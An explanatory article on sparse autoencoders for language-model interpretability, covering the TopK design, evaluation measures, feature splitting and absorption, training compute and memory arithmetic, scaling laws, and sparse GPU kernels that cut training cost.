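# Compute-saving architectures for very wide sparse autoencoders

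## What is a very wide sparse autoencoder, and why build one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, build these dictionaries because many entries match something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in code, or sarcasm. Many published dictionaries have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, while a very wide one has millions. Training one that large takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed a series of designs that aim for the same width with less.

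### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model's state for that token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. The vector's length, d, is fixed for each model. It ranges from 2,048 to 5,120 across the seven models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of public dictionaries for the Qwen family. Most of the dictionaries discussed here take their activation vectors from the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds its output to and later layers read from.

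Single neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, are hard to interpret. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, examined random samples of 50 neurons and 50 dictionary entries from Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model. The neurons typically became active in several unrelated contexts, and the dictionary entries were much easier to interpret. The entries also mostly did not duplicate individual neurons, since for 82% of those checked, no neuron in any preceding layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry.

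The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space and uses far more directions than the space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The remaining overlap does little harm because any one token involves few concepts. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so its activity looks like a jumble when viewed alone. SAE training assumes this hypothesis holds and searches for a large set of directions, a handful of which suffice for each token.

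### The TopK autoencoder

An SAE has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit, or latent, has an encoder direction that detects something in the activation vector and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the width, M. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, uses "feature" only for what the model itself represents, since research still has to establish whether a given latent matches a feature. Researchers choose M, which need not equal the unknown number of features in the model.

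Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, work done at OpenAI, applied the TopK version to very wide dictionaries. It has two equations:

encode: z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

decode: x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation vector and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc has M rows of d numbers, and multiplying by it gives each latent a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has M columns, one direction per latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the offset plus the sum of the k columns whose scores were kept, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

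In a toy example with d = 2, M = 3, k = 1 and no offset, latents A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) in both encoder and decoder. For the activation x = (2, 4), the scores are 2 for A, 4 for B, and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 for C. TopK keeps only C, so z = (0, 0, 4.4) and the reconstruction is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. Without C, TopK would keep B, the reconstruction would be (0, 4), and the squared error would be 4. Adding C gives the dictionary more latents than the space has dimensions, and it removes 84% of the error with still only one active latent. But the encoder has to score all three latents to choose one, and in a dictionary of millions this scoring is a large part of the compute.

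Two other activation rules are common. The older one passes the scores through a ReLU, which zeroes negative values, and adds a penalty on the total activation (the L1 penalty) to keep most latents inactive. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, a bias that TopK avoids. The other rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes anything below it, so the number of active latents can differ from token to token. TopK uses exactly k latents for every token regardless of difficulty, which its proponents at OpenAI thought was probably suboptimal.

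### How researchers judge a dictionary

Sparsity, often written L0, is the average number of latents active per token. In a TopK dictionary it is k. Reconstruction error is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If the average in the toy case were zero, that guess would give x a squared error of 2² + 4² = 20, and the normalised error would be 0.64 / 20, or 3.2%. The explained variance is the remaining 96.8%. Real figures are averages over many tokens.

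Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, yet it would reveal no structure. Comparing dictionaries of different widths by their error has the same problem, because a wider dictionary can reach low error more easily at the same k.

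Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when its activation is replaced by the reconstruction. Researchers record the model's loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse, in three conditions: with the original activation, with the reconstruction, and with the activation set to zero. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the interpretability site Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists these losses as 2.94, 3.05 and 12.44. The share recovered is (12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94), or 99%. This measure can make a poor reconstruction look good, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much.

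A latent that has stopped activating is called dead, and the common test is whether it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. Dead latents use memory and computation but contribute nothing, so the number of live latents describes a dictionary better than its nominal width does.

### Two dictionaries from 2024

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, among the first at the scale of commercial models. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents and used the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The live width fell further below the nominal width as the dictionaries grew. About 2% of the latents were dead in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and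 65% in the widest, which had about 12 million live latents. Going from 4 million to 34 million latents multiplied the nominal width by eight but the number of live latents by only a little over four.

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, for 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents died, which left about 15 million alive, more than in the Anthropic dictionary with twice as many latents in total. They credit this to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first detects the same direction it writes, and to adding an auxiliary loss. This loss gives dead latents a training signal again by having them reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Without any such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

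The GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, which is excellent by the usual measure. Gao and colleagues preferred a harsher comparison. They found that GPT-4 running on the reconstructions was only as good as a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This second figure is a better guide to how much of the model's ability the dictionary still misses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the 7% figure measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and that matching the active latents to features of the model takes further evidence. The OpenAI team acknowledged this, writing that many of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

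### What the extra width buys

When researchers widen a dictionary, some of the new latents split a concept the narrower dictionary already represented into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The narrowest Claude dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the widest had eleven. Other new latents represent concepts the narrower dictionary missed. For example, the two wider dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes that had no nearby counterpart in the narrowest.

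The main reason to build a wider autoencoder is that it covers more concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their widest dictionary. They also counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in the training data, using 100 to 200 concepts per category, and found that frequency explained much of whether a concept got its own latent. A concept had a 50% chance of getting one when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live latents.

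That extrapolates a long way from three dictionaries and a sample of single-word concepts. A combination of latents can also identify a concept that has no latent of its own. As Templeton and colleagues note, one latent for large non-capital cities and another for New York State would together identify New York City. Still, anyone looking for a rare and specific concept, such as a particular dangerous chemical, would rather find one latent than guess the right combination. Gao and colleagues also found that, with k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

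It is less clear whether width helps on practical tests. On GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, the OpenAI team's measures of latent quality generally improved with width. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports no such gain at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. It uses a standard benchmark that measures how well a few latents can classify text across 113 tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dictionaries with 32,768 to 524,288 latents, a sixteenfold range, all scored between 0.77 and 0.79, while a classifier that reads the raw activations scored 0.93. This is weak evidence that width is useless, because the test can't resolve such small differences between dictionaries and none was trained on more than 909 million tokens.

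Greater width can also do harm through feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that seems to detect tokens starting with S but does not activate on the token "short". Instead, a latent specific to "short" activates and adds the "starts with S" direction along with its own. This happens because training rewards sparsity. Since "short" always starts with S, one latent can represent both facts, so one activates instead of two with no loss in reconstruction.

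They reproduced the effect in a toy model with four known features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one exactly. Then they changed one feature so that it occurred only when another, more frequent one did. The latent for the frequent feature switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the latent for the rarer feature output both features' directions. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

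Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and on Gemma 2 2B the rate rose with both width and sparsity. Splitting is fairly harmless by comparison, because a researcher can find the pieces and combine them. In one dictionary, for example, the pieces were separate latents for tokens beginning with a capital and a lower-case L. With absorption, a latent that looks like a reliable detector of deception, for example, could miss the cases where a narrower latent fires instead. A wider dictionary may therefore have latents for more concepts, but its general latents may be less reliable. Later nested designs are meant to fix this problem.

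### How wide dictionaries are now

The large public suites released since 2024 have mostly spread their latents over many dictionaries. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in which no dictionary has more than about 65,000 latents. The suite reaches millions by adding up latents across dictionaries. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and a 65,000-latent dictionary at each of three sites per layer gives about 5.5 million. Even with dictionaries of only 16,384 latents, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the pathways by which models compute their answers, used 425,984 latents in total across 26 layers. A large total is a poor substitute for width at one layer, because the same concept can have a latent at many layers.

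*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the widest dictionaries in a current suite, which are for Google's Gemma 3 models.

| Suite | Models | Latents per dictionary | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B parameters | 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M | 16K and 256K at every layer; 64K and 1M at four layers per model, 1M on the residual stream only |
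| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K, 64K, 80K, 128K | Residual stream, every layer |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 16K, 65K | Three sites at every layer for 1.7B and 4B; residual stream of the first nine layers for 8B |

The Gemma suite also includes million-latent dictionaries that each span four layers. But its widest single dictionary has about 1/32 as many latents as Anthropic's 2024 dictionary, and Google recommends 64K or 256K for most users in the *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card. He and colleagues found that on attention outputs, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, their 65K dictionaries preserved the model's predictions less consistently than their 16K ones at equal sparsity. They suspect that splitting and absorption caused this.

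Outside the suites, chanind-goodfire trained a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100 (a data-centre graphics processor), with Gemma 2 2B running on the same chip. The run lasted 200 steps, enough to show that training at that width fits in memory. The quality measurements only went up to half that width.

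## What does a wide dictionary cost, and what do scaling laws project?

The million-latent run on a single H100 lasted only 200 steps. Fully training a dictionary takes much longer. OpenAI, for example, used 40 billion tokens for its 16-million-latent dictionary of GPT-4. The compute needed to train the dictionary on each token also grows in proportion to its width. Training requires compute for both the dictionary and the language model that supplies the activations, as well as memory for the dictionary's weights and the scores that the encoder computes before TopK.

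### The arithmetic of a training step

Training works through the tokens in batches. The SAE first rebuilds each activation vector, which is the forward pass. The training program then works backwards from the reconstruction error to find how a small change in each weight would alter it. These quantities are the gradients, and an optimizer uses them to adjust the weights. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide a training step into six main computations:

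- The encoder forward pass scores every latent against the activation vector.
- The decoder forward pass adds up the decoder directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent.
- The decoder gradient combines the reconstruction error with the latent values to give the change for each decoder weight.
- The latent gradient carries the error back through the decoder to each latent.
- The encoder gradient combines the latent gradient with the activation vector to give the change for each encoder weight.
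- The pre-bias gradient carries the latent gradient back through the encoder to the offset b.

A dense SAE performs every multiplication, even where a latent is zero. Each of the six computations therefore does one multiplication and one addition for each entry of an M × d matrix. That is 2Md FLOPs per computation, so a full training step takes 12Md FLOPs per token.

A common rule of thumb gives the same total. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per token for each active weight: 2 in the forward pass, 2 to carry the error back, and 2 to compute the weight's own gradient. An SAE has 2Md weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, so the total is 6 × 2Md = 12Md. The toy dictionary with three latents in two dimensions has 12 weights and takes 72 FLOPs per token. If a design leaves part of the dictionary idle for a given token, the rule counts only the weights in the rest.

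The optimizer adds little compute because it updates each weight only once per batch, and most of OpenAI's batches held 131,072 tokens. The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used to reduce dead latents added about 10%.

Much of the 12Md FLOPs goes to multiplying by the zeros that TopK leaves. Skipping them could reduce the decoder's forward pass from 2Md FLOPs to 2kd. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips these zeros everywhere except in the encoder's forward pass, which has to score all M latents to find the top k. This limits the saving to about sixfold.

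### Running the model under study

Activation harvesting means running the language model on text and recording its activation vectors. The model's weights stay fixed, so harvesting needs only a forward pass, which takes 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters. This estimate leaves out the computation of attention scores, which depends on the length of the text and not on N. It is also somewhat high for a dictionary at an early or middle layer, because the forward pass can stop there.

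Training one dictionary takes as much compute as harvesting activations for it when 12Md = 2N, or M = N / (6d). For a model with 7 billion parameters and d = 4,096, that width is about 285,000 latents. Well below it, a more efficient dictionary design hardly reduces total compute. For a single dictionary with 16,384 latents on that model, harvesting would take 95% of the compute. The designs in this field are therefore for people who want hundreds of thousands of latents or more at a layer, or who train dictionaries at many layers from one harvest.

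Researchers can also store the activations and reuse them for several dictionaries or repeated passes, but this requires substantial storage. At 2 bytes per number, a vector of length 4,096 takes 8 KB, so a billion of them take 8 TB. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested how small the store can be on Llama-3.1 8B. In runs of 1.28 billion tokens, they could shrink it with negligible loss of quality by 32 to 64 times for a dictionary of 16,000 latents, but only by 4 to 8 times for one of 128,000, because the number of distinct activations needed grew roughly in proportion to width.

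### Checking the bill

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied how training for step-by-step reasoning changes a model, and their appendix estimates the compute for several dictionary methods. For ordinary SAEs of width M at each of L layers, trained on T tokens, the formula is

total = 2NT + 12MdLT.

Their model has 7.6 billion parameters, 28 layers and activation vectors of length 3,584, and they used 380 million tokens. Harvesting the activations takes 2 × 7.6 billion × 380 million, or 5.8 × 10^18, FLOPs regardless of the dictionary's width.

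| Latents per layer | Harvesting | Training 28 dictionaries | Total | Harvesting's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 5.8 × 10^18 | 3.7 × 10^18 | 9.5 × 10^18 | 61% |
| 32,768 | 5.8 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 28% |

Both totals match those Hu and colleagues published. This confirms the formula but not the actual compute, because they used the same rules of thumb rather than counting operations on a machine.

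They did report a running time for their own method, which took about four and a half days on two A100 chips, the generation before the H100. They estimate that it used 4.8 × 10^19 FLOPs, including the extra passes through the model that its additional losses require. That is roughly 6 × 10^13 FLOPs per second for each chip. Other programs will run faster or slower, but this rate is good enough for converting FLOPs into time.

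### Sixteen million latents for a 7-billion-parameter model

We compare designs using one example dictionary. It has M = 2^24 (16,777,216) latents, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, and k = 64. It covers one layer of a model with N = 7 billion parameters and activation vectors of length d = 4,096.

| Item | Formula | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | 2Md | 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token |
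| Full dense training step | 12Md | 8.2 × 10^11 FLOPs per token |
| Harvesting | 2N | 1.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token |
| Weights | 2Md | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer state | 16 bytes × 2Md | 2.2 TB |
| Scores before TopK | 2 bytes × M | 34 MB for each token in the batch |

At this width, training the dictionary takes 59 times as much compute as harvesting, and the encoder forward pass alone takes about ten times as much as harvesting. The dictionary also has about 20 times as many weights as the whole language model, although it covers only one layer. Pretraining the model would take 6N FLOPs per token, or 4.2 × 10^10, so training the dictionary takes about 20 times as much compute per token as pretraining.

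Over 40 billion tokens, the total is 3.4 × 10^22 FLOPs. That is enough compute to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens. At the speed Hu and colleagues' chips ran, this would take one A100 about 17 years, or a thousand A100s a little over six days. A large company could afford that for one layer. Repeating it for every layer would be much harder to justify, and few academic groups could do it for even one.

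Memory is a separate obstacle. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into memory, introduced the usual count of 16 bytes per weight during training. The weight itself takes 2 bytes as a 16-bit number, and its gradient takes another 2. The optimizer takes the other 12, because it keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics of its gradient, at 4 bytes each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. The example's 1.4 × 10^11 weights therefore need 2.2 TB, which would fill 28 chips with 80 GB each. The language model needs only 14 GB for its weights, because harvesting involves no gradients or optimizer. Gao and colleagues also kept a moving average of the dictionary's weights, which would add another 0.55 TB at 4 bytes per weight.

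The scores can take even more memory. A plain implementation stores every latent's score for every token in the batch until TopK runs, although TopK keeps only 64 of every 16.8 million scores. For a batch of 131,072 tokens, the scores take 4.4 TB, twice as much as the weights and everything stored with them. A batch of 4,096 tokens, a typical size in earlier work, would need 137 GB. Processing a batch in smaller pieces lowers the peak but loses some of the parallel speed that large batches are meant to provide.

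Gao and colleagues split their widest dictionary into 512 parts of about 32,000 latents each. Finding the top k latents overall required comparing latents across chips, so the chips had to exchange candidates at every step. Because a FLOP count leaves out this communication, a design that halves the FLOPs does not necessarily halve the time.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, even at the one layer they studied. Finding all of them at every layer would take much more compute than training the model had, which they considered untenable. They hoped for SAEs that need less compute, perhaps by using a mixture of experts, in which each input uses only a small part of a large network. They also hoped for SAEs that could learn rare features from less data.

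### Error against compute

To estimate how much compute a larger dictionary needs, researchers fit a scaling law to a series of smaller training runs and extrapolate. Templeton and colleagues used one to plan their 34-million-latent run. With d fixed, their compute was proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, and they varied both. The lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best use of additional compute was to increase both numbers, with the latents growing somewhat faster than the steps. Their loss combined reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, so its values do not apply to TopK dictionaries.

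Gao and colleagues fitted reconstruction error alone, for TopK dictionaries on GPT-4. In the conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues give the lowest normalised error for a compute budget C as

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084,

where C is a fraction of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4. The constant 0.09 is the floor, or irreducible error, which no amount of compute removes. The rest is the reducible error.

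| C, as a share of GPT-4's pretraining | Reducible error | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth (10^−9) | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth (10^−7) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth (10^−5) | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| All of it (1) | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The first three rows fall within the plotted range, though the smallest dictionaries did not follow the trend. The last row extrapolates far beyond that range. It implies that using as much compute as GPT-4's entire pretraining to train a dictionary for one of its layers would still leave 15% of the variance unexplained.

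With an exponent of 0.084, reducible error falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes only about 18% of it, and halving it takes about 3,800 times the compute (2^(1/0.084)). If a dictionary had used one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, halving its reducible error would take nearly 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Its total error would fall only from 0.24 to 0.16, because the floor stays the same.

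Gao and colleagues themselves called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Researchers train a language model for its predictions, so lower prediction loss is the aim, but they train an SAE for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. The dictionaries along the curve also differ in width, which favours the wider ones at the same k because their choice of active latents can carry more information. A dictionary with 32,768 latents and k = 32 has about 2^362 possible sets of active latents, so the choice of set can carry at most about 362 bits. With 2^24 latents and the same k, the limit is about 650 bits. Some of the fall in error could come from this extra capacity without the latents becoming better descriptions of what the model represents.

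Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not be sure their scaling laws tracked what they cared about. They used the loss as a guide because dictionaries with a low loss tended to be interpretable. The 3,800-fold figure is best read as the increase in compute needed for better reconstruction. It does not measure how many more concepts the extra compute would yield.

### Width, sparsity and training length

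Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving, regardless of compute. This gives the best error their method can reach at each width, and they fitted it as a function of both M and k. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write the formula in a form that is easier to read:

error = A(k) × M^−a(k) + B(k).

The floor is B(k), and a(k) is the width exponent, which sets how quickly the reducible error falls as the dictionary gets wider. With the coefficients from OpenAI's fit to GPT-4, rounded slightly and with ln for the natural logarithm, the three parts are

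A(k) = 0.61 × k^0.26

a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 × ln k

B(k) = 0.27 × k^−0.085.

| k | Width exponent a(k) | Extra width to halve the reducible error | Floor B(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 71 times | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 37 times | 0.19 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 16 times | 0.17 |

Extra width therefore reduces loss more when more latents are active, and the loss floor is also slightly lower. Gao and colleagues restrict the formula to small k, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

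For M = 2^24 and k = 64, the formula gives a reducible error of 0.07 and a floor of 0.19. If that held for the 7-billion-parameter example, more than two thirds of its remaining error would remain however wide the dictionary was. However, the fit is for GPT-4 and includes no dictionary this wide. The OpenAI team left its 16-million-latent dictionary out of the series because the team ran out of compute before it converged.

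The floor is uncertain. The compute curve puts it at 0.09, while the joint formula puts it above 0.15 for every k the team plotted, from 32 to 512. A converged dictionary should do at least as well as one that stopped early, so the two fits cannot both be right when extrapolated far beyond the data. The measured runs mostly lie well above either floor, and small differences in the fitted slope can change the estimate considerably.

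Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to have a floor, since a wide enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but including a floor made the fits substantially better. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure. As an extreme case, they trained dictionaries on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The width exponent was 0.04 for the noise and about 0.26 for the activations, so halving the reducible error would take more than 30 million times the width for the noise, compared with about 14 times for the activations. A noise-like component would therefore look like a floor over any practical range of widths.

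All of this comes from a single layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues later used 844 public dictionaries to fit the width exponent for each layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that it varies with the geometry of each layer's activations.

Wider dictionaries also need longer training. The number of tokens to convergence grew as about M^0.6 on GPT-2 small and M^0.65 on GPT-4. Since compute per token is proportional to M, the total compute for a dense SAE on GPT-4 grows as about M^1.65. Doubling the width takes 1.6 times the tokens and 3.1 times the compute. Halving the reducible error at k = 64 takes 37 times the width and so about 390 times the compute. This is much less than 3,800 times, mainly because the joint formula has a higher floor and so a smaller reducible error to halve. The lower figure doesn't mean that the same quality takes less compute.

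Tokens cannot keep growing more slowly than latents forever, because each latent gets fewer examples to learn from as the dictionary widens. On this trend, a dictionary a thousand times wider would be trained on about 90 times the tokens, so the average latent would activate about an eleventh as many times during training. In the worked example with 40 billion tokens, the average latent still activates some 150,000 times. But a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would turn up only about 40 times, and very wide dictionaries are supposed to add such rare concepts. At some width, the number of tokens will have to grow at least as fast as M, and training compute will then grow at least as M^2.

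Compute can also be estimated from concept coverage instead of reconstruction error. By the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, reaching concepts ten times as rare takes about ten times as many live latents. If OpenAI's rule for training length also applied, compute would rise by 10^1.65, or about 45 times. This estimate is rough because it combines rules from different models and different SAE designs. It suggests that reaching rarer concepts takes much more compute, but is more feasible than better reconstruction appears from the 3,800-fold figure.

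Larger subject models increase the compute required further. In the GPT-4 family, across about six orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, larger models needed more latents for the same error and had a worse width exponent. Larger models also usually have longer activation vectors, so both M and d in the 12Md formula increase.

### Three ways to bend the curve

A new design can improve on these 2024 baselines by cutting compute by a constant factor, improving the scaling exponent, or lowering the loss floor. Which of these it does matters a great deal for very large models.

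A constant-factor saving means that any given error can be reached with the same fraction of the original compute. On logarithmic axes, the curve of error against compute shifts left without changing shape. The saving is fully realized when dictionary quality is held fixed, but using the saved compute to train a bigger dictionary brings much less benefit because the curve is so flat. Under the GPT-4 compute fit, a sixfold saving used this way lowers the reducible error by 14%, and a hundredfold saving lowers it by 32%.

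A better scaling exponent gives an advantage that grows with scale. The exponent improves if error falls faster as the dictionary widens, as it did for TopK in OpenAI's comparison with ReLU dictionaries at 128 active latents per token, where TopK's lead increased with width. It also improves if compute per token grows more slowly than the dictionary width M. If compute per token grew only as the square root of M, without reducing quality or changing the training length needed at each width, total compute would grow as M^1.15 instead of M^1.65. Halving the reducible error at k = 64 would then take 64 times the compute instead of 390. Gao and colleagues expected mixtures of experts to substantially improve the "asymptotic cost" of training, meaning how compute grows at very large widths.

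Lowering the floor removes error that extra compute cannot remove. At one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, halving the floor from 0.09 to 0.045 would reduce error as much as using 77 times the compute. Raising k lowers the floor only slightly in the joint formula, and it makes each activation harder to interpret because it involves more latents. A larger reduction would probably require a dictionary that can represent structure that a sparse sum of fixed directions misses.

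All of these improvements lower error for the same compute, so they look the same at any single budget. Telling them apart requires training dictionaries over a wide range of budgets, with the same k and the same rule for when to stop training.

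## How much do sparse kernels save?

Sparse kernels reduce the arithmetic needed to train a wide TopK dictionary by a factor of almost six, without changing the dictionary. The factor can't go higher because the encoder still has to score every latent.

A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs in many parallel copies, each computing one block of the result. PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, has fast kernels for multiplying dense matrices, but they perform every multiplication, even those by zero. In an SAE, this wastes nearly all the work after TopK, because only k of the M latents are nonzero.

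In the toy dictionary with three latents in two dimensions, TopK kept only latent C, so z = (0, 0, 4.4). A dense decoder computes

first entry: 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 4.4 × 0.6 = 2.64

second entry: 0 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 4.4 × 0.8 = 3.52

This takes Md = 3 × 2 = 6 multiplications, four of which are by a latent value of zero. A sparse decoder looks up C's direction and scales it, which takes kd = 1 × 2 = 2 multiplications. With 65,536 latents, d = 4,096 and k = 64, the two counts are 268 million and 262,144, so the sparse decoder does 1,024 times fewer multiplications. This ratio is always M/k, which is about 262,000 for the 16-million-latent example.

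### OpenAI's two kernels

Gao and colleagues wrote one kernel that multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one and skips the zeros. It handles the decoder's forward pass, as in the toy example, and the decoder gradient. A latent that is zero for a token adds nothing to the reconstruction, so that token doesn't change the latent's decoder direction. The encoder gradient works the same way. TopK blocks the gradient to every latent it has zeroed, so each token changes only k rows of the encoder.

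Their other kernel multiplies two dense matrices but computes only chosen entries of the product. It is used for the latent gradient, because the reconstruction error and the decoder are both dense. Up to a constant, each latent's gradient is the dot product of the error and that latent's decoder direction. In the toy case, the error is (2, 4) − (2.64, 3.52) = (−0.64, 0.48). A dense program would compute −0.64 for A, 0.48 for B and 0 for C, then discard the first two because TopK had switched A and B off. The kernel computes only C's gradient, which is 0 because 4.4 is already the best value for C.

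The pre-bias gradient doesn't need either kernel. A dense program multiplies every token's latent gradient by the encoder weights and then adds up the results. Adding up the latent gradients first gives the same answer with a single multiplication for the whole batch.

| Computation | OpenAI's method | Dense FLOPs per token | FLOPs per token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | Unchanged | 2Md | 2Md |
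| Decoder forward pass | Dense times sparse | 2Md | 2kd |
| Decoder gradient | Dense times sparse | 2Md | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | Chosen entries only | 2Md | 2kd |
| Encoder gradient | Dense times sparse | 2Md | 2kd |
| Pre-bias gradient | Sum over the batch first | 2Md | 2Md / batch size |

### The sixfold ceiling

The dense column adds up to 12Md. Dividing it by the total of the last column gives the saving:

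saving = 6 / (1 + 4k/M + 1/batch size)

With k = 64 and a batch of 131,072 tokens, this is 5.9 for a dictionary of 16,384 latents and just under 6 for one of 16 million, so even a fairly narrow dictionary gets almost the whole saving. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) gives the same reason for the limit in a network of two matrices with a TopK step between them. Choosing the top k requires every score, so only the second matrix can take less compute.

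In the 16-million-latent example, the compute for training the dictionary falls from 8.2 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. Harvesting still takes 1.4 × 10^10, so the total falls by a factor of 5.5. At the A100 speed used earlier, 40 billion tokens would take one chip about 3 years instead of 17. Training the dictionary would still take ten times as much compute as harvesting, and its compute per token would grow in proportion to M.

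The auxiliary loss that revives dead latents adds little compute for the same reason. It typically picks the 512 highest-scoring dead latents, using scores the encoder has already computed. By operation count, this should add about 6% for a dictionary of 32,768 latents and almost nothing for one of 16 million. OpenAI's figure of about 10% is higher, which may mean that the sparse steps take longer than expected from their operation counts.

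### Why speed lags behind the count

A chip has to fetch two numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching is often slower. A dense kernel can fetch a block of decoder weights and use it for many tokens, while a sparse kernel fetches k decoder directions for each token and can rarely reuse them.

Timings by alepot55 in *Flash-SAE*, an open-source library from 2026, show the effect clearly. The tests ran on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4070, and used 65,536 latents, d = 4,096, k = 64 and a batch of 1,024 tokens.

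| Step | PyTorch | Flash-SAE | Speedup | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and TopK | 22.9 ms | 21.7 ms | 1.06 times | 20% |
| Decoder | 18.0 ms | 1.3 ms | 13.6 times | 97% |
| Full forward pass | 40.9 ms | 23.0 ms | 1.78 times | 25% |

The sparse decoder does 1,024 times fewer operations but runs only 13.6 times faster. It fetches 64 directions for each of 1,024 tokens, or 65,536 in total, which equals the number of directions in the dictionary. Unless the chip's cache supplies some of the directions that were already fetched, the sparse decoder therefore reads as much weight data as one pass over the whole decoder, about 537 MB. The encoder also limits the gain for the full forward pass, which would be only 1.9 times faster even if the decoder took no time.

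*WaveAlign* (2026) reports the same shift in the attention step of a video generator running on an H100. Arithmetic limited the speed of dense attention, while memory bandwidth limited every sparse version. The sparse versions did fewer operations, but their memory traffic did not fall in proportion.

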